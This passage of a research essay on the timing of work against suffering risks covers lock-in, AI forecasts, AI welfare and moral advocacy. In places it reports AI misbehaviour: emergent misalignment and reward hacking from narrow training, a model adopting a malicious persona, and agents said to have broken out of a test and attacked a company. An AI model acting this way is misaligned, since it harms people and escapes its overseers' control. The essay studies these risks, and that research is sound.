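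The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways, and he criticises both arguments. Even if the arguments succeed, they would not by themselves show that we should wait, because MacAskill's measure of influence leaves out the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in. The model he borrows from Trammell includes that chance in a separate discount rate. You can therefore agree that 2100 would be a better time to act and still act today, because you may not get the chance in 2100.

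The base rates count against a lock-in that settles everything within our lifetimes, since that would give us extraordinary influence. They are much weaker evidence against our losing the chance to act on one particular s-risk, because different centuries might each close off different possibilities without requiring anyone to be among the most influential people in history.

In his more recent work, MacAskill puts the chance of lasting effects rather high. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, he expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. Neither estimate comes from a statistical model. On his estimate, later people could still influence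 about two-thirds of the variance, but losing a third in one century would be remarkable in a future that might last for millions of years.

### Dangers that return every century

A present danger may give little reason for early action if it will be just as great in every later century. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a simple model of extinction in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of *v*, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A long possible future doesn't raise that value, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

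The case for acting now depends on the period of danger being short and followed by great safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century.

Thorstad doubts that we are in such a period. Some people expect humanity to grow wiser, for instance by uniting competing nations, but uniting would reduce risk far less than necessary. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so it would give them at most twenty times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord estimates the natural risks at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad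 takes more seriously a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction usually blame technology.

Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under one body able to manage it. That is close to the regime that Finnveden and his colleagues describe, so we can't use his doubts to judge whether lock-in will soon end the present period of openness.

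His point still matters for s-risks. Early prevention has lasting value only if the world can eventually reach a safe persistent state. If the world has a 5% chance each century of entering a persistent state full of suffering, and no safe persistent state is possible, preventing the disaster this century only delays it. But if the world also has a 15% chance each century of entering a safe persistent state, and the odds stay the same, averting the disaster this century leaves the world with a three-in-four chance of eventually ending up safe. Finnveden and his colleagues accordingly suggest that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out permanently.

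### Whether a vast future dilutes our influence

Baumann responds to the worry about dilution by pointing out that we come before nearly everyone else. MacAskill accepts that this is an advantage but calculates that it is small. The first person who ever lives has only twice as many successors as the median person. The difference is even smaller for someone deciding whether to wait. If 100 trillion people are still to be born, at ten billion per century, someone born 200 years from now will have 99.98% as many successors as someone born today.

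However, counting successors ignores whether they can undo what we did. Baumann says that dilution applies as long as later individuals are autonomous. Under a self-enforcing constitution, or in a star system already claimed by others, they might be free in most respects but unable to change the decisions that matter for s-risks. Coming first would then increase our influence by far more than a factor of two. Without lock-in, later people can reverse our choices and Baumann's reply has little force, so it adds to the case for an early closing date only if one already has reason to expect lock-in.

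### How far the forecasts diverge

Since two of the three routes depend heavily on advanced AI, forecasts of its arrival give a rough idea of when those routes might open. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. He means systems capable of taking over the world, at a time when science and technology are advancing at least twice as fast as before. He chose this definition because people mostly use forecasts to work out how long they have to make a difference. He couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months, and he wants some people to prepare for a world where AGI comes after 2040.

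Others forecast different events:

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world, with scientific progress at least doubled | Median 2038 |
| MacAskill, summarising his 2025 paper | The start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up dramatically | More than a one-in-three chance within ten years |
| Machine learning researchers, in a 2022 survey that DiGiovanni cites | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2059 |

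The survey is the oldest of the three and deserves less weight, because AI has advanced much since 2022. Ord and MacAskill may disagree less about dates than about what will happen. Ord thinks AI systems improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, although he finds one credible. People also disagree widely about when humans might settle space. In 2020 MacAskill thought humanity might stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, while *Beyond Existential Risk* says widespread settlement might become possible soon after AGI.

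None of these is a forecast of lock-in, or of digital minds that can suffer. Ord suggests that even an extraordinarily intelligent AI system might begin like a brilliant graduate in a first job, and need anything from six months to twenty years to match experienced people in senior roles. A regime that wanted to replace its generals and officials with AI would face a similar delay. Finnveden and his colleagues also expect highly stable institutions might take some time to develop after AGI. But a dictator who takes power before AGI could bring the closing date forward. Using 2038 as the closing date for every s-risk that involves AI could be wrong by decades in either direction.

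### Estimating a closing date

A rough date is still possible for a particular s-risk if one works backwards from the decision that would make it unpreventable.

1. Name the last decision that could still prevent the s-risk, and the people likely to make it.
2. List what would make that decision irreversible. Usually this means that someone has the technology to enforce it and wants to do so, and that nobody else has the power to overturn it.
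3. Estimate the earliest, middle and latest dates by which all of this might be true.
4. Subtract the time that prevention would need, including time to persuade people. This gives a range of dates for starting work.
5. Estimate when later actors will have the knowledge that is missing now, and how likely it is that they will still have time to use it.

Settlers around distant stars might run simulations full of suffering. The last chance to prevent this might pass when the first ships leave without binding rules. If transformative AI arrives in 2038 and the ships leave 10 to 100 years later, that chance would end between 2048 and 2138. If negotiating the rules takes 20 years, work would have to start between 2028 and 2118. These delays are only guesses, but writing them down shows that the one between advanced AI and interstellar travel matters most. Learning more about it would narrow the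 range more than a better forecast of AI would.

If the knowledge needed to write good rules will probably arrive in 2080, negotiations that start then will end in 2100, so waiting can work only if no ships have left by that year. In MacAskill's example, acting now has a 60% chance of success and acting later, if it is still possible, has an 80% chance. With those figures and no gain from savings, waiting is better only if the probability that no ships will have left by 2100 is above 75%. Someone who cannot name a last decision has no good basis for calling the s-risk urgent, although finding one may be useful research.

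The estimate should change when the conditions do. These would be some of the signs:

| Route | The closing date is probably nearer if | It is probably further off if |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preserving AI or regime | A government hands its army and police to AI systems that no court or rival can check | Major powers agree not to build superintelligence and can verify that the others comply |
| Space settlement | Someone tests craft that could found a settlement around another star without help from Earth | Governments ban the acquisition of resources in space until they agree on rules |
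| Rules for digital minds | A treaty sets their legal status permanently, with AI systems to enforce it | Laws and treaties lapse unless governments renew them |

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes both the temporary ban on claiming resources in space and the renewal clauses. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause, because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium would stay in place until society found a compelling reason to lift it. He thinks that a long moratorium might come to seem normal and become easier to maintain. But it could also leave many companies and governments just below the threshold, ready to race as soon as it ended. There would then be less time between the first warning and the last decision, even though the moratorium had nominally postponed the closing date.

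## Whether later actors will want to prevent the suffering

Later actors might understand an s-risk and have time to stop it, but still let it happen because they don't care enough. Suppose that in 2120 a government could ban painful simulations with a single law. If most legislators think simulated minds don't matter, or don't want to upset the companies that run the simulations, the suffering will continue.

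Later actors' willingness to act adds a condition to MacAskill's example, in which the chance of success is 60% now and 80% later. If the chance to act is 90% likely to remain open, and savings earn nothing, waiting is better only if later people are more than 83% likely to want to use it. The condition matters most to someone who leaves the work to strangers. A donor who saves in a fund for preventing suffering passes on the motive with the money, at least until the fund's managers come to value other things. But a fund can't pass laws, so it would still need governments or companies to care.

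### Who is harmed and whether they can object

Later governments will have a selfish reason to avoid a war that could destroy their cities, so we can expect them to work hard to avoid one. They have no such reason to help beings who cannot vote, protest or fight back. If a trillion simulated minds suffer on servers that nobody inspects, the people who could stop it lose nothing by letting it continue, and some of them make money from it. Baumann thinks humanity has a poor record of moral concern for "voiceless" beings under its control. He thinks a similar lack of concern for artificial minds might lead to a particularly serious s-risk, because people could create them in vast numbers.

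Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future societies would come to aim at what is good, explains why past moral progress may not help such beings. Societies became less cruel to many groups of people because those people argued, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do these things, and although digital minds might be able to, their makers could design them never to complain, or even to enjoy a kind of servitude that is still bad.

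Many s-risks fall between these extremes. A regime that tortured digital copies of its enemies would probably also mistreat its living citizens, who would want to overthrow it for their own sake. Whether an s-risk is safe to leave to later actors therefore depends partly on who besides the victims would lose from it, and how much power those people would have.

### Why later people might care enough

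One reason for optimism is that most people care at least a little about suffering. They might not give up much to prevent it, but they may not have to, because technology can lower the cost of preventing it. For example, a company might have to choose between running simulations with minds that suffer and paying 1% more for an equally useful design that involves no suffering. If its customers will pay only 0.5% extra, the company will run the minds that suffer. If engineers then cut the difference to 0.1%, the company can switch to the painless design, even though nobody cares more about suffering than before.

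Growing wealth could have a similar effect. Most people want things for themselves and also want, perhaps weakly, to do some good. Selfish wants usually become less pressing as people satisfy them, so someone who became a million times richer might spend most of the extra money on others. Forethought finds this plausible up to a point, but notes that the very rich don't behave this way now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants may also have no limit. A person might always want another thousand years of bliss, or want to collect galaxies. Forethought expects altruistic spending to take a larger share of resources in future, but doesn't conclude that it will take most of them.

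People's values may improve. People often disagree about moral questions because they disagree about facts or have made a mistake in reasoning, and AI advisers could help with both. Patient and altruistic people also tend to save more, so over a long time they might own a larger share of the world's wealth. However, patient people can be selfish or badly mistaken, and their savings won't have time to grow if the most important decisions come soon.

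Baumann grants that the optimistic argument has some merit, but total suffering could rise even if the argument is right about the typical life. If the share of beings who suffer severely fell from 10% to 0.1% while the population grew a million-fold, ten thousand times as many beings would suffer severely.

### The precedent of factory farming

Baumann's main reply to the optimists is factory farming. Farmers and companies adopted it to produce meat for millions of people as cheaply as possible. It causes immense suffering, though hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. The industry did not exist in 1900, but by 2025, according to Forethought, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. DiGiovanni gives a similar figure for 2020, but it covers all land animals killed for meat, so comparing the two can't show whether the total is still rising. Neither figure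 includes fish.

Factory farming casts doubt on the idea that mild concern is enough to prevent suffering, and also on the idea that technology, wealth or broader moral progress will prevent it. New technology made cruel farming cheap long before it offered a cheap replacement for meat. As people grew richer, they bought more meat. And the industry grew while many societies were improving their treatment of women and minorities, so moral progress on some questions doesn't guarantee progress on others.

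Digital minds might fare better than farm animals, because an engineer might be able to choose a mind that cannot suffer, while a farmer has to work with pigs as they are. If that mind did the same job at almost the same cost, slight concern about suffering could be enough for people to choose it. The precedent of animal farming would be more worrying if suffering made a mind more useful, or if nobody could tell which designs suffered.

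Factory farming may also be temporary, because meat grown without animals could become cheaper than ordinary meat. But at 70 billion animals a year, a delay of fifteen years means more than a trillion animals killed. With digital minds the numbers could be far larger, so a society that always corrected its mistakes after a few decades might still cause an s-risk.

### Would reflection lead people to the same values?

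Forethought concludes that, even under favourable conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. This is a reason to doubt that later people will do much better once they have thought harder about ethics with AI's help, as optimists might argue.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of them, people with different ultimate aims may want very different worlds. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, so even if people's values are similar now, they could diverge widely with more reflection.

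AI advisers might not reconcile them, because people can choose advisers who share their assumptions. Politicians already appoint advisers who broadly agree with them, and ask how to carry out their programme without inviting questions about its basic values. People may also decline to follow advice they believe is right. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present would probably still buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer put their partner's interests above a stranger's.

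The essay reaches much the same conclusion whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange that people ignore them, or people may avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to agree.

However, the essay uses a demanding standard, which is whether people would agree well enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain. MacAskill, who co-wrote it, expects a surviving civilisation to achieve only about 5–10% of that value. Preventing s-risks requires much less agreement, because people who could never agree on the best possible life can agree that torture is terrible. They may still disagree about which beings count morally, or refuse to pay to protect them, so the essay's reasons for doubting people's motivation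 apply more directly to s-risks than its reasons for doubting that they will agree.

The essay is more hopeful about trade. If most people care little about digital minds, and treating them well costs little, a minority who care a great deal could pay the others to do it, much as someone today can buy a piece of rainforest to stop loggers from clearing it. The essay considers minorities as small as one person in a million. Trade would fail if the minority had nothing to offer, if the majority banned the deal, or if a very small group held all the power and none of them cared. If these obstacles can be overcome, it may be enough to ensure that some people with resources still care, which is much easier than changing everybody's values.

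### Conflict and malice

Baumann points out that the optimistic argument doesn't apply to s-risks that arise from escalating conflict or malicious intent. It depends on suffering being an unwanted side effect that people will remove once doing so is easy enough. But someone who makes a threat has a use for the suffering, and a sadist wants it for its own sake. Neither would switch to a painless alternative, and more efficient technology would let both cause more harm with the same resources.

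As with the campaign for digital minds, extortionists can exploit compassion. Forethought adds that giving in doesn't undo the harm. Someone who cares about animals and hands over resources to stop an extortionist from mistreating them will probably still think the world is worse than it would have been without the extortionist. If people with good values are also less willing to make threats, they may gradually lose their resources to those who do. On views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the future's value.

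A legal system might prevent these threats, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept one that reliably did so, or that it would last. Forethought says it hasn't studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because people who learn about such threats can become more likely to make them.

A few malicious people could cause large-scale suffering if they had enough power. The kindness of most people would not help much if they couldn't restrain the few who were malicious. DiGiovanni mentions the systematic cruelty of past dictators and adds that AI systems might develop vengeful motives through selection pressures like those that produced such motives in humans.

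Even so, later actors will often have selfish reasons to prevent these s-risks. Both sides usually lose when a conflict escalates, and most people would rather not live under a sadistic dictator. If later actors fail, the cause may be distrust or weakness rather than a lack of motivation. Someone who wants to help now might therefore do more good by working out how rivals can make agreements they trust than by trying to make future people more compassionate.

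### Leaving the moral question to wiser people

Doubt about one's own values can also be a reason to wait. Suppose you lean towards suffering-focused ethics but think there is a 40% chance that you are wrong. You could try to shape the future according to your present view, or you could help humanity survive and leave the decision to people who have thought about it for longer. They could ban dangerous simulations or decide not to settle space if they conclude that preventing suffering matters most, and act differently if they don't. Extinction would take away that choice, and so might writing your present view into an AI system that nobody could later correct.

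DiGiovanni reports a version of the argument from option value that he attributes to MacAskill. In this version, putting survival first may be a mistake according to your current best guess, but the harm from this temporary mistake is smaller than the benefit of discovering, and being able to act on, moral priorities that you would otherwise have neglected.

An option has value only if someone is able and willing to use it well. DiGiovanni argues that futures with s-risks tend to be those in which typical human values no longer determine what happens. AI systems might permanently disempower humans and then cause vast suffering, or people might settle beyond each other's reach before they have thought carefully together. In either case, humanity or its creations would survive, but the wise discussion would never happen or would have no effect.

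In an invented example, there are a hundred equally likely futures in which civilisation survives. Careful and compassionate people control 60 of them, and two of those would contain an s-risk if the people in charge didn't reflect any further. In the other 40, power belongs to indifferent AI systems, cruel rulers or nobody in particular, and 18 of these contain an s-risk. Leaving the decision to the people in the first group can prevent at most two of the 20 s-risks, however wise they become, because they don't control the futures that contain the other 18.

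The real proportions are unknown, and DiGiovanni's reply may be too generous to typical human values. Humans were firmly in control when they built factory farms. The option value argument depends on people who have power, are willing to change their minds, and will accept the sacrifices involved in acting on their conclusions. Humanity can meet these conditions only if it survives, and it may not meet them even then.

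Part of the case for waiting still holds despite the objection. Nobody should be confident enough in any current moral theory, including suffering-focused ethics, to make it permanent. Well-governed futures could also contain s-risks that only further reflection would reveal. The more weight someone gives to moral views on which a flourishing future would be enormously valuable, the stronger their reason to protect humanity's survival.

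Moral uncertainty doesn't justify leaving s-risks alone. Most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad, and a mechanism that stops an AI system from carrying out threats doesn't commit later people to any theory of ethics. DiGiovanni adds that averting s-risks from AI might be easier than making sure that AI systems never have the goal of disempowering humans, or that a particular person might be better at it. Even someone who wants to leave every moral question to later people has reason to prevent power from becoming concentrated and to keep important decisions reversible, because otherwise there may be nobody suitable to leave those questions to.

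### The 2026 dispute over AI welfare

The current debate about how to treat systems that might be able to suffer gives some evidence of how motivated people are to prevent that suffering. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, describing the values and behaviour it intends the model to have. In it, the company says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, but considers the question serious enough to warrant caution. In February, when Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and then set up a blog for it.

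MacAskill and Lucius Caviola, who directs Cambridge Digital Minds, defended this kind of caution in a July 2026 *Guardian* essay, which elDiarioAR published in Spanish as *¿Podría la IA tener conciencia?*. They say that most surveyed experts think conscious AI is possible in principle, and that a team including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. Scientists probably won't settle the question within the next few years. If companies do create artificial moral patients, there could soon be so many that their combined interests outweigh those of all humans.

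MacAskill and Caviola don't trust people to notice suffering. Until the 1980s, doctors routinely operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia, believing that they felt no pain. The babies couldn't say otherwise, and the belief was convenient for the doctors. MacAskill and Caviola predict that AI companies will behave similarly, by always setting the standard for moral status just above what their current systems have reached. They recommend starting with measures that would help AI systems if those systems matter morally and be only a small burden if they don't. Developers could let a model leave a distressing conversation, which Claude can already do, or store its weights so that it could be restored later. MacAskill and Caviola think it is too risky for now to let AI systems vote or own property, but they oppose laws that would rule this out forever.

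Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, takes the opposite view in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, saying that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He regards Anthropic's approach as circular because the company trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and people then treat Claude's expressions of that uncertainty as a sign that it may have an inner life. MacAskill and Caviola report that Claude gave figures between 5% and 40% when testers asked how likely it was to be a moral patient, but on Suleyman's account such answers are no evidence that it is one.

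He also argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, since it seems to have evolved to help organisms survive and language models have no bodily drive to keep themselves stable. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), which he cites, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. But Suleyman's greatest concern is safety. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face after exchanging more than 70,000 messages. He asks readers to imagine how much harder such agents would be to control if they also believed humans were violating their rights.

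Other writers accept parts of both positions. Susan Schneider, in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, sees no compelling evidence that today's chatbots are conscious, because they learned to talk about inner lives from human writing. Yet she warns that people who unknowingly build systems that can suffer could cause suffering on an industrial scale. She would look first at stranger cases, such as living human neurons grown on a computer chip. A philosopher interviewed in SciTechDaily's *We may never know if AI is conscious, says Cambridge philosopher* distinguishes consciousness from sentience, which involves experiences that feel good or bad. He thinks a self-driving car that consciously saw the road would be remarkable but would raise no ethical problem unless it also had feelings about where it was going.

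The dispute gives mild reason to hope that later actors will care. A leading company has taken precautions on behalf of systems that may not be able to suffer, which is more than doctors once did for babies. But those precautions cost little, and a company that interviews a model before retiring it can still retire it. A better test would be whether a company gave up a profitable way of training or using its models because they might suffer. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* says such limits could be costly for consumers and investors as well as companies, so all of them would have a financial reason to resist.

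Someone who would protect any being they believed could suffer might agree with all of Suleyman's essay, so it isn't evidence of indifference to suffering. S-risks involving the suffering of AI systems will never arise if he is right about consciousness and companies keep building systems that feel nothing. But if he is wrong, a general refusal to consider AI welfare would make the mistake harder to discover.

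The public is divided too. Down To Earth describes a survey of 1,202 Americans in which 45% thought AI could never become conscious, 23% thought it could, and the rest were unsure. Better science might eventually narrow that disagreement, but it wouldn't necessarily make people act. Most people agree that pigs can feel pain but still disagree strongly about how to treat them.

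## Which kinds of work gain from an early start

### Five effects of timing

Later actors may not care, which is a reason to do something now, but it doesn't show what to do. An hour of work can be worth far more at one time than at another, and the difference depends on the kind of work. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes five effects that cause this. The essay is about dangers such as human extinction, but most of its reasoning also applies to s-risks.

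Nearsightedness is the only one of the five that favours working later. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that policy mattered more than technical work. She would not be to blame for failing to foresee this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she understood the danger better.

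Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it if it isn't. An early correction is worth more because all later work benefits from it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several.

Self-improvement also gains from an early start because it can benefit all the work that follows, which is why people usually go to university at the beginning of their careers. For Ord, self-improvement includes political influence, better time management and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse, provided that the improvement lasts and takes little effort to maintain.

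Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested now might buy twice as much work in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a young movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

The last effect, serial depth, arises when one stage of work has to end before the next can begin. A crew of any size has to build the ninth storey of a skyscraper before the tenth. If preventing a risk needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring extra researchers at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord is least certain about this effect, because the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most.

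He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on the movement's growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If he is comparing both with the same hour of later research, an hour of movement building today would be worth more than a hundred hours of specific research today. The figures are guesses, but even a much smaller gap would matter to someone choosing between the two.

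Some readers thought he undervalued direct work. In the comments on the EA Forum's copy of the essay, one reader said that people who want to do research are drawn by interesting research, and that talk about research draws people who like to talk instead. Another suggested that people who start early do a larger share of the total work. A third replied that taking the easiest problems leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects cancel out unless early results cause more people to join. That exception may well apply to s-risks, since so few people work on them that one good paper could noticeably enlarge the field.

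### Ord's advice after its first decade

Ord advised concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth in the decade after 2014, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was that roughly human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. This put most of the risk from AI about 25 to 35 years away.

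The decade is over, and the gap has shrunk. Ord's current median for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years away, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Nearsightedness is therefore now a weaker reason to wait on s-risks that depend on AI. Researchers can study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, and another ten-year delay could use up most of the remaining time. Much less has changed for s-risks that depend on settling distant stars, and the 2014 advice on those still looks sound.

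In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that founding fields, doing foundational research and building organisations still have substantial expected value, because they would be especially useful if AI arrived late. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. A one-in-five chance that it comes too late lowers its expected value by only a fifth. But he also thinks direct work on AI safety and governance is more valuable when few people are doing it, a consideration his 2014 essay left out. In the interview with Wiblin, he adds that work aimed at an early arrival of AI is more concrete.

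### Concepts and typologies

Working out what an s-risk is and how one might come about is mostly course setting. If Baumann's typology had left out deliberate harm, people might have spent years studying careless companies while overlooking threats. Later research also depends on this work, since nobody can test whether an AI system is becoming spiteful until someone has suggested that spite is worth testing for.

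Knutsson would like to see a list, still missing, of ideas that might make s-risks more likely. Researchers could write it without any new technology. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie listed similar "risks from philosophy" for extinction, such as the idea that justice requires carrying out a threat of revenge. A list for s-risks might include the view that adding more and more happy lives is morally important even if extreme suffering also increases.

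If the forecasts are wrong, little of the work on classifying suffering risks by cause is wasted, because the classification doesn't depend on a date. Detailed studies of particular scenarios are more likely to be wasted. For example, an analysis of how asteroid-mining companies would treat their digital workers is useless if nobody mines asteroids.

### Bargaining and threats

Research on bargaining looks for ways that powerful agents could settle disputes without anyone carrying out a threat. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) considers surrogate goals a particularly promising proposal. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an AI system's designers don't otherwise care about, added in the hope that threats will target it instead of something that matters. Suppose an AI system protects digital minds, and its designers make it care just as much about a worthless crystal. An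 extortionist could then threaten to smash the crystal, and if the bargaining broke down, nobody would suffer.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies these improvements because early AI development could remove the option of adopting them. If it is right, this work has a deadline. The steps also have to be done in order. Someone has to find a mechanism, check that it won't backfire, turn it into a request that an AI company can act on, and then persuade the company. According to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had started drafting policies to propose to AI companies. They were also studying when promoting these improvements might undermine them.

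These proposals will be wasted if powerful AI systems never bargain with each other, or if they would adopt such mechanisms anyway. More general work would still have some value. Baumann suggests legal research on how laws against extortion could apply to nations, multinational companies or new kinds of agents. Some of that research would help restrain human extortionists even if powerful AI systems were never built.

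### When to spread concern for all sentient beings

When to start moral advocacy depends on whether we can do what Baumann calls "pass the buck" to our successors, who could gather more information and still choose to campaign later. He doesn't think it is clear that expanding people's moral concern is especially urgent now, and says this depends on whether we expect a lock-in of values or another pivotal event soon.

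Without lock-in, moral advocacy could matter enormously even if its start date hardly matters. Suppose that a campaign starting today would persuade most legislators by 2060 to protect digital minds, and that the same campaign starting fifty years later would persuade them by 2110. If values remain open to change and the new concern lasts for a million years, the delay loses only fifty of those years, and there may not be many digital minds to protect during that time.

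Starting a campaign early matters much more if values could be locked in. If a world government made its values permanent in 2090, a later campaign would achieve nothing, while an earlier one might have shaped those values. Even a 5% chance of lock-in between 2060 and 2110 would be a much better reason to start now than fifty extra years of concern.

However, an early campaign helps only if its effects last until then. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, considers the objection that values may return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, as an ecosystem does. If half of a campaign's effect disappeared every thirty years, only an eighth would remain after ninety. Campaigners who expected lock-in in ninety years would do better to wait. Baumann replies that the effect might grow if the people they persuade persuade others in turn. He cites democracy, feminism and anti-racism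 as large changes that advocacy helped bring about, but he isn't sure whether to expect a campaign's effect to grow or shrink.

People also disagree about what caused those changes. Slavery may have ended because abolitionists campaigned against it or because industry made slaves less useful. If technology determines people's values, early campaigners may be wasting their time. Baumann thinks values and technology probably influence each other, since concern for animals can also speed up the development of cultured meat.

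He has another reason for starting early, which is that some of the people a campaign persuades will later be able to influence important events, even if public opinion doesn't stay changed. A student who hears the argument today might be advising a government on AI in 2045, but someone who first hears it in 2076 would be too late to do that. Such a campaign can also be much smaller, because it needs to reach only a few suitable people. Baumann finds it promising to shape the values of those who shape technology.

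Early arguments may also have more influence on questions that are new to people. Baumann notes that people often hold whichever values they encountered first. Most people already have habits and opinions about farm animals, but many have barely thought about digital minds. This is a reason to make the argument early, but also to make it carefully, because a bad first impression could last as long as a good one.

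If the forecast of lock-in is wrong, early advocates will have given up the chance to campaign later with better information, but their efforts may still do some good. Their work doesn't require a detailed picture of the future, but it assumes that human values will influence the future and that better values lead to better actions. The second assumption isn't always true. For instance, many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, although wild animals often suffer there.

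It seems reasonable to let later campaigners persuade most of the public, unless lock-in this century is a serious possibility. It is more urgent to reach the people who may train the first very powerful AI systems or write the first rules for digital minds, because they may make their decisions long before public opinion has changed.

### Better political institutions

Political reform is a kind of self-improvement for a whole society. Polarisation makes compromise harder and conflicts worse, and Baumann mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible ways to reduce it. He also wants to keep people with strongly malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, out of power. These measures could help against many s-risks, including some that nobody has thought of.

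DiGiovanni thinks shaping institutions is especially helpful if lock-in is unlikely to come soon or is impossible to prevent. If AI made a dictatorship permanent in 2035, a voting reform that would have calmed politics by 2060 would come too late. With more time, the same reform could improve decades of decisions. But if the next government can easily repeal the reform, its supporters will have to keep defending it, and it won't be the kind of lasting improvement Ord had in mind.

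Better government would still benefit citizens if the forecast were wrong, so little of the effort would be wasted. But many other people already want better government, and this is the main reason for someone worried about s-risks to work on something else. DiGiovanni makes this point about polarisation, which many people are trying to reduce for reasons unrelated to s-risks.

### Experiments that had to wait for language models

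Technical work on AI systems is a case where waiting helped. When Althaus and Gloor set out their definition of an s-risk in 2016, nobody could test what makes a modern language model malicious, because none existed. A researcher designing the experiments then would have had to guess how such systems would work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies the "personas" of language models, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together. In one experiment, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained a GPT model on a small amount of bad code, and its behaviour became malicious outside coding too. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. The Center lists their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, among its publications.

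Owain Evans, one of the researchers, thinks the model was most likely playing a role, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with him. It seemed to make sense of the bad code by becoming a character who would sabotage somebody's program. When OpenAI repeated the study, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

Further experiments showed that training a model on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, could also lead to emergent misalignment. A case study found that emergent misalignment could occur even when the training examples contained no misaligned behaviour. Someone checking training data for malicious examples could therefore miss the problem.

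The Center's researchers also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. They ask the model to show an unwanted trait during training, and it then tends to show the trait less when nobody asks for it. The Center reports that Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that results from it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists a follow-up titled *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Conditionalization is when a model ties what it learns to the prompts used in training. A trait might then fade in a test because those prompts are missing, making the method look better than it is.

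Research on model personas bears on s-risks because a powerful AI system with a malicious persona might cause suffering deliberately. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, want to find out how such personas emerge and how to prevent them, and they think success would probably reduce the risk of extinction too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* emphasizes spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. In 2025 the center's researchers tested whether training a model on zero-sum games would make it spiteful in general, but they had not published the results by the end of that year. The published experiments show that narrow training can make existing models malicious, but they fall far short of showing that a future system would deliberately torture anyone.

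By waiting for suitable models, researchers avoided experimenting on the wrong ones. But the Center had already been identifying and measuring properties that might make powerful AI systems more likely to create suffering before it began studying how malicious traits emerge. This earlier work gave its researchers a better idea of what to look for.

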